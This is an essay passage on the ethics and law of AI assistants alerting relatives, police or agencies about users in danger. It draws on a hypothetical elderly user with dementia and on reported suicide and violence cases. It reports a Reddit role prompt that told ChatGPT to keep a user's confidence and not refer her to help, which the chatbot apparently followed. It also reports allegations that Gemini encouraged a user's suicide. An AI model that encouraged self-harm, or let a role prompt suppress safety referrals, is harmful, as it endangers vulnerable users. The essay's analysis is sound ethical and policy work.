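The daughter may well ask whether she is on the private list. Ruth can truthfully answer that the arrangement doesn't let anyone in the family see it. Since the company may contact only Joan and the bank, the list matters mainly when something changes, for example if Joan dies and an employee starts looking for the next of kin. A swindler could also exploit the list by persuading Ruth to add Joan. The company should treat that as an attempt to cancel and ask Ruth about it the next morning.

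A helpful relative might also offer to handle any appeals, but then Ruth would have to complain about an alert through someone who may have wanted it. Ruth can choose an advocate instead, and the witness should suggest one from outside the family. Ruth's daughter shouldn't be able to use an appeal to demand an alert that the company has decided not to send.

Even with these protections, a family that has controlled Ruth for years may get the arrangement it wants, and she may tell the witness it was her own idea. If the witness has serious doubts, the company should refuse to set up alerts, but the assistant can still warn Ruth about swindlers.

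### If Ruth objects in October

By October, Ruth has met the man and sent him $1,400 in a month. On two mornings she thought the total was about $200. The assistant shows her the message for Joan. She is furious and tells it not to send anything, so it stops and asks her again the next day.

Ruth might say, "I know what I signed. Joan would ring me, and she'd be right to worry. But I'd sooner lose the money than have her know about him." She is confused about the sums, but she understands who would be told, why she once wanted that, and what she risks by refusing, so her earlier consent no longer justifies telling Joan. The company has to cancel the arrangement, even if all its staff think she will regret it.

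Or the man may have told her what to say. The assistant can ask whose idea it was to cancel and suggest that she talk to someone at the bank before she decides. The overnight pause gives her time away from him. But if she understands all this and still cancels, the arrangement ends. A swindler who can persuade Ruth on one of her good mornings can therefore defeat it, because any rule that prevented this would also keep her from changing her mind.

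In a third version, Ruth insists she never signed anything. The assistant shows her the document and explains it, and the assessor visits twice, in the mornings. Ruth can't remember what the message is for, and each time she believes Joan is about to take her house. The assessor concludes she can't make this decision. The payments match what she described when she was well, she confirmed the arrangement in August, and Joan would learn very little and get no power over her. Here her advance consent can justify sending the message despite her objection, but it doesn't oblige anyone to send it. If the thought of Joan knowing terrifies Ruth and the bank can keep holding the payments, the assessor can advise the company not to tell Joan.

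## May an assistant alert someone when nothing was agreed in advance?

Most people never set up an arrangement like Ruth's. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst in Washington, D.C., used ChatGPT in 2024, when the service gave her no way to name someone for it to contact. That autumn she became anxious and had trouble sleeping. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log* that Rottenberg did not confide in the therapist she was seeing. Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she was going to kill herself after Thanksgiving.

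Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry. According to RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, the prompt instructed Harry above all not to betray her confidence. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final* adds that she told it not to refer her to professionals or other outside help.

On 14 December she phoned her parents from West Virginia and said she had considered taking her own life. They drove there to collect her, and she persuaded them it had been a passing thought. She died on 4 February 2025. Six months later her best friend thought of looking at her ChatGPT log. Reiley has asked whether OpenAI should have programmed ChatGPT to report the danger to someone who could have intervened.

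Rottenberg's case shows that a chat log can contain a plan, with a date, that a therapist, close friends and attentive parents know nothing about. She had no known cognitive impairment, so we can learn little about dementia from her case, and her distress doesn't by itself show that she lacked the capacity to decide who should know.

It is much less clear that an alert would have saved her. Sophie had already warned her parents once herself, then talked them out of their fears. A message in January might have given them reason to doubt her reassurances, but she might have explained that away too. And if she had known that Harry could contact them, she might never have confided in it. Reiley told WKBW that the family can't know whether Sophie would have been more likely to confide in a person if she hadn't had ChatGPT.

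### Ruth at the door

A case involving dementia makes it easier to see what could justify an alert. Suppose Ruth never set up any alerts. At half past eleven one January night, when it is -12°C outside, she tells the assistant on her phone that she is about to walk two miles to the station to meet the man. She thinks it is late morning, but the first train doesn't leave until six. When the assistant tells her the time, she says its clock is wrong, she is going anyway, and it mustn't tell anybody. Like Wongbandue, she is confused and setting out alone to meet someone she knows only online.

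The argument for alerting someone goes like this:

1. Ruth is likely to die or be badly hurt soon unless somebody acts.
2. There is serious doubt that her refusal of help is voluntary and informed.
3. The person who would get the alert is likely to help her and unlikely to harm her.
4. No milder step would protect her in time.
5. A policy of sending alerts in cases like this does more good than harm across all users.
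6. So the operator may alert that person, telling them only what they need to know in order to help.

The argument also relies on soft paternalism, which most opponents of paternalism accept. Its conclusion is that such an alert is permissible, which leaves open whether an operator ever has a duty to send one. The answer may depend on whether the danger is to the user or to somebody else.

### How soon is "imminent"?

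Critics of the first premise can object that nobody can tell when a danger is imminent. Rottenberg named a time, after Thanksgiving, but she died almost ten weeks after the holiday, which fell on 28 November in 2024. If OpenAI had alerted her parents at the end of November and they had found her safe, they might have thought it a false alarm, although the danger was real. An operator that alerts families before it is sure will contact a great many of them about people who were never going to act, but waiting until it is sure may mean alerting them too late.

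The reply is that imminence matters mainly because it affects how much time is left for other steps. If someone names a date three weeks away, the assistant has three weeks to persuade them to tell their therapist, so an alert on the first day is premature. By the day before that date, an alert may be the only step left. In Ruth's case, the assistant has only minutes to try anything else.

The operator can also give more weight to some statements than to others. Reiley distinguishes a wish to be dead, which many depressed people express, from a person's statement that they will kill themselves on a particular day. This distinction excludes most people who talk about despair and picks out those for whom failing to alert anyone would be worst. Reviewers who use it still won't be good at predicting suicide attempts, since even clinicians predict them badly.

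Ruth's payments fail this premise, because she will lose her savings over months and her bank has time to step in.

### Doubting a refusal

Ruth is wrong about the time, and her plan depends on that mistake. She wants to meet a train, not spend six hours outdoors in the cold, so she is in nearly the same position as Mill's man on the unsafe bridge. The assistant has told her the truth, but she can't take it in. That is good evidence that her refusal is uninformed, and the operator can see this without knowing her diagnosis.

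Suicide is a harder case. An operator who assumes that anyone planning to die must have an impaired will, and that their refusal therefore never counts, is reasoning in the circular way Wicclair complained about, because the choice itself becomes the proof that the person can't choose. That assumption would also permit an alert about a man with a terminal illness who has thought for a year about an assisted death, where the law allows it, and doesn't want his brother to know yet.

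So the doubt has to come from something other than the plan. The person may be drunk, may not have slept for days, or may have changed abruptly within a few weeks. They may also be relying on false beliefs. Reiley thinks her daughter was convinced that she had ruined her own life through greed and that everybody was disappointed in her, and says none of it was true. If Rottenberg's plan was based on those beliefs, there was reason to doubt that it was an informed choice, even though she was articulate and seemed well to most people who met her.

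Depressed people are often right about their lives, and an operator can't check what someone's friends think of her, as a critic may point out. The premise therefore requires only serious doubt, not a finding. Someone who acts on a doubt should do no more than is needed to resolve it. In a suicidal crisis, that means bringing in someone who can talk properly with the person at risk. It doesn't justify whatever a frightened relative might do next. An alert is more than a brief delay because it can't be taken back, but death is irreversible too.

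### Family, emergency services or a protection agency?

The third premise requires a recipient who is likely to help. A company that has never met Ruth's family can't know whether her relatives are kind, and the nearest relative is sometimes the cause of the danger. If the company has no good reason to trust any of her contacts, the argument doesn't justify alerting one of them, but the company can still alert an institution.

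| Recipient | What they can do | What can go wrong | When they fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative or friend | Ring her, go to her, stay with her | They may be the danger, may overreact, and can't forget what they learn | Someone trustworthy is close by, and a short message is enough |
| Emergency services | Reach her quickly, search for her, take her to hospital | They may frighten her, detain her, or leave after a short talk | Her life is in danger tonight |
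| Protection agency | Investigate, arrange help, deal with an abusive relative | It may act too late, and relatives may learn of the case from its questions | Abuse, neglect or exploitation that is likely to continue |

In the case of Ruth at the door, the best person to alert may be her friend Joan, if Joan lives five minutes away and answers the phone. The message could say that Ruth has gone out on foot towards the station, that she seems confused about the time, and that it is dangerously cold. It needn't mention the man. Ruth's daughter is her next of kin, but that doesn't make her more useful if she lives an hour away. If Joan doesn't answer, the assistant should contact the emergency services and give them Ruth's likely route.

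In a suicidal crisis, it is less obvious whether to alert emergency services or a parent. Emergency services can come at any hour, but Reiley notes that many people use chatbots partly because a chatbot can't have them committed against their will. A parent may be gentler. Rottenberg's parents set off for West Virginia as soon as she called them, but they also believed her when she said she was better. Someone with clinical training might have been harder to persuade.

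Involving the police also doesn't guarantee protection. Officers released Poddar before he killed Tarasoff, and they let Wongbandue go. Both decisions turned out terribly, but it would also be dangerous if police could hold anyone a chatbot company was worried about.

A protection agency would be of no use to Ruth in the snow. It suits slower dangers, such as a son hitting his mother or a man taking her savings.

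### Trying everything else first

The fourth premise is only useful if the operator decides beforehand which steps it will try and how long each may take. Otherwise the operator can always claim that it tried everything, even though a critic can always think of another question it might have asked. For Ruth, the steps might be telling her the time, showing her the timetable, offering to ring Joan with her on the line, and telling her that the assistant will contact someone if she goes out. Together these could take three minutes. The last step warns her and gives her a chance to object, and it may be enough to make her stop and ring Joan herself.

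Someone set on dying may respond to a warning by closing the app or acting sooner. If there is specific evidence that a warning would have this effect, the operator has a reason to leave it out, just as doctors may choose not to tell a patient when doing so would be unsafe. A general worry that users would rather not hear about alerts isn't a good enough reason.

It isn't clear how many milder steps ChatGPT tried with Rottenberg. According to WKBW, it appeared to follow her instruction not to refer her elsewhere, but Reiley's *New York Times* essay quotes it urging Rottenberg to reach out to someone. She had a therapist, so the chatbot could have offered to help her write two sentences for her next appointment. It could also have offered to connect her to a crisis counsellor immediately. Reiley says people who work in mental health have discussed this kind of link, which brings a human into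 the conversation. The user would still decide whom to talk to, and her family would not be told.

A user's instruction to keep quiet shouldn't prevent these offers. Rottenberg had authority over who learned her secret, but the software could still tell her that help was available.

### Would people stop confiding?

The fifth premise is the weakest, because alerts may deter people from confiding. Reiley, who has more reason than most to want alerts, thinks many people use chatbots because they don't have "the power to rat them out".

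Suppose we count only lives saved. Let *h* be the chance that the assistant's ordinary support saves someone who confides a plan to it, and *a* the extra chance that an alert adds. Let *d* be the share of people in danger whom the policy deters from confiding, and *t* the chance that someone it deters tells a person instead and survives because of that. Without alerts, the assistant saves a share *h* of the people in danger. With them, the share who survive is (1 − *d*)(*h* + *a*) + *dt*. So the policy saves more lives than it costs if

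(1 − *d*)*a* > *d*(*h* − *t*)

Suppose ordinary support saves 10% of those who confide, an alert raises that to 15%, and nobody who is deterred turns to a person. The policy then saves lives on balance only if it deters fewer than a third of those who would otherwise confide. If telling a person saves 5% of those deterred, that limit rises to half. These numbers are invented. Nobody has good figures for any of the four variables, and *t* stands for what Reiley says her family can't know.

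The formula leaves out false alerts, lost trust and the harm alerts do to people who would have survived anyway, all of which count against the policy. It also can't justify an alert that doesn't satisfy one of the earlier premises. Even if telling families about every dark remark saved lives on balance, a company still wouldn't be entitled to disregard an informed refusal.

Defenders of emergency alerts can fairly reply that doctors and therapists also make exceptions to confidentiality without proof that the exceptions save lives overall. But patients generally know that those exceptions exist, and a professional applies them to one person at a time. A company that wants to send alerts on uncertain evidence should at least begin with the clearest dangers, tell every user what could trigger an alert, and publish how many it sends and what happened afterwards. If users in danger stop confiding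 in the assistant, the company should stop sending alerts. On present evidence, the premise is plausible for a rule limited to cases like Ruth at the door, where the danger comes from confusion and few people would think to hide it. It is much less certain for suicidal thoughts, which people already hide.

### Does a therapist's duty carry over to AI companies?

So far the argument has been about what an operator may do. Reiley says a human therapist, unlike ChatGPT, would have had to escalate a plan like her daughter's. Therapists' duties vary more than this suggests, and a therapist can often meet them by treating the patient or arranging a hospital stay, without calling the patient's parents. But whether operators have similar duties has become a serious legal question, largely because of a case about danger to others.

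In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, after it flagged her conversations about extreme violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the authorities and decided against it. As Lior recounts, the company's threshold for doing so required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge. The province's premier, David Eby, suggested that OpenAI may have had a chance to prevent the killings.

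Lior argues for extending a narrow form of therapists' *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies, because a company with special knowledge of a serious threat and the means to pass on a warning is in a similar position. The duty may even be easier to justify for AI companies, since therapists have to break a strict professional confidence and American AI companies are under much weaker confidentiality rules. In a shorter article, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes that the duty arise only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case.

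The point about confidentiality is the weakest part of this argument. Users can expect privacy even when the law protects it weakly, as Rottenberg's instruction to Harry shows. WKBW quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that people who talk to a doctor or lawyer have legal privilege and that "we haven't figured that out yet" for ChatGPT. It would be strange to treat that gap as a reason to disclose more. A danger that justifies a warning now should still justify one if Congress passes a strong privacy law next year.

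Lior also sees difficulties with the proposal. Moderators aren't clinicians, and violent talk often names no victim. A company could also try to escape the duty by monitoring less and arguing that it can't be blamed for what it never learned, though Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. A broad duty could instead encourage companies to monitor everybody, which could give governments access to many private conversations.

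These difficulties don't rule out a narrow duty to protect other people. The residents of Tumbler Ridge had not accepted any risk, and Van Rootselaar's wish for privacy, if she had one, did not oblige them or OpenAI to keep silent. But hindsight makes OpenAI's decision look easier than it was. Nobody outside the company knows how many other suspended users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

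Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, perhaps with warnings to the authorities or designated relatives. Lior's example is *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit filed in March 2026. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, took his own life in October 2025 after what his father describes as a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. The complaint alleges that Gemini encouraged him, and that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks but no one restricted it. Lior suggests that even adult users might need to name an emergency contact.

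If the allegations are true, Google could have stopped the chatbot from encouraging him, which was more urgent than contacting his father. A company can owe a duty of care for its own product, including a duty to have a competent person review an account after the third flag instead of the thirty-eighth, even if we haven't settled who else should be told.

A legal duty to alert relatives would be harder to defend. If a company can be sued for staying silent but hardly ever for a mistaken alert, its lawyers will advise it to send one whenever there is any doubt, and users like Ruth will be harmed by mistaken alerts. When only the user is in danger, it seems better for the law to require a competent response from the company, and to permit but not require an alert in the rare cases that meet all five premises.

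### What OpenAI does about danger now

OpenAI already contacts outsiders without users' agreement. Its *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that in some sensitive cases it "may contact others who are best positioned to help". That could include a relative, but the wording is too vague for Ruth to tell whether her daughter might get a call.

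Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Without one, readers can't tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. The count also doesn't show how many referrals were justified. A useful report would include how many people the police found to be in danger or dangerous, how many complained, and how many referrals concerned a user who was a risk only to themselves.

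### Twelve state laws

American legislators have so far required less than Reiley or Lior want. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compare the twelve state laws on chatbots that hold continuing, human-like conversations. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

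All twelve require operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis or mental health services. Several also cover other dangers, such as violence to others, eating disorders or a severe emotional crisis. Tobey and colleagues describe no provision that requires a company to tell an adult's family.

Three of the states, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, go further and require procedures for escalating repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting crisis information, the operator must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. That phrase doesn't by itself require the operator to contact the user's family. A company might comply by bringing in a counsellor, though a court could conceivably decide that it should have done more for some users.

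These laws would do little for Ruth. They might cover her assistant, depending on the state and how human-like the product is, since most of the laws exempt chatbots that serve business or other narrow purposes. But neither being deceived about love nor walking to a station in the cold is a form of self-harm. The disclosure provisions would probably help her most. All twelve laws require operators to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and Washington's requires them to prevent a chatbot from telling any user that it is human.

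The federal Stored Communications Act may matter more to a company deciding whom to call. It lets providers of certain communication services disclose messages to a government body if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. It has no matching exception for disclosure to relatives. How far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled, but the lack of that exception might well be enough for a cautious lawyer to prefer calling the police to calling the daughter. An alert that quoted nothing Ruth wrote would raise fewer legal problems.

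### Data protection in the EU and the UK

Under European law, by contrast, a company needs a legal ground before it may use or share anyone's personal data. Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one for emergencies, allowing a company to process data when necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", essentially their life.

Any use of data about someone's health or sex life must also meet a condition in Article 9. The vital-interests condition applies only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". The UK has kept both rules. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, considers that an organisation can't rely on this condition if the person can consent but refuses.

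This condition is stricter than the emergency argument, whose second premise requires only serious doubt. Rottenberg could type a reply and was legally an adult, so the condition probably wouldn't have covered telling her parents about her state of mind. Ruth at the door may well be incapable of consenting, but the operator would have to judge that in a few minutes from a dozen messages. The safest course is to send Joan as little health information as possible. "Ruth has gone out on foot in the cold. Please check on her" reveals much less than an account of her dementia.

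In the UK, another route is Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows organisations to use sensitive data to safeguard an adult at risk. This means someone who needs care and support, is in danger of neglect or harm, and can't protect themselves because of those needs. The organisation must show a substantial public interest and have one of three reasons for acting without consent: the person can't give it, the organisation can't reasonably get it, or asking might undermine the protection. None of these easily covers someone who was asked, understood and refused.

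A neighbouring provision covers health data used to protect the economic well-being of an adult who is less able to protect it because of injury, illness or disability. It could apply to Ruth because she has dementia, and it might help a bank that wants to record why it is watching her account. But the same limits on acting without consent apply, and if the bank could stop the payments, an operator would still have to explain why her daughter needed to know.

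In 2025 Parliament also made safeguarding a vulnerable person a "recognised legitimate interest", so an organisation relying on it doesn't have to weigh it against the person's own interests each time. This makes the first legal step easier but doesn't remove the extra condition for health data. Other European countries have their own safeguarding laws, so an alert that is lawful in England might not be lawful in France. All these grounds permit disclosure, but none of them requires a chatbot company to contact a relative.

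### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

AI companies also publish rules for their models, such as the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that a model has to use its own judgment when its instructions don't cover a situation, but must still serve what people intend and accept their oversight. Taken alone, the instruction to use its own judgment could encourage a model to message Joan.

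The Spec's passages on human agency, by contrast, weigh against alerting someone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This rules out alerting Ruth's daughter on the grounds that a clear-thinking Ruth would surely want her to know. The guidance fits less well when Ruth is already putting on her coat and has no time to reflect.

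In the new text, OpenAI also tells models not to reveal private information when they draw on a user's history, and not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. So a model that Ruth has told not to contact her daughter shouldn't ask another agent to do it, or put a hint in the shared calendar. OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. The previous year's version, OpenAI (2025), already listed controlling side effects as a way to limit harm from a model's errors, along with giving users the information to make their own decisions.

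Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec because the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Under that rule, Rottenberg's prompt should have stopped working once she mentioned a plan.

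Under the same document, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and, for now, rule out reporting serious human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no established way of handling such reports. An alert about Ruth wouldn't be whistleblowing, because she hasn't done anything wrong, but all three reasons still apply to it.

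These rules govern what the model does in a conversation, not what the company's staff may do after software flags that conversation. OpenAI's models, for example, should leave decisions to the user, but its reviewers may contact the police. That division is sensible for an emergency alert if a reviewer can respond within minutes. At half past eleven at night, with Ruth on her way to the station, an hour's wait could be too long. A company that wants its assistant to act faster would have to give it a tool for contacting people and state exactly when it may use it.

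Ruth also can't assume that a model will follow the published text. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that the models people are using "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
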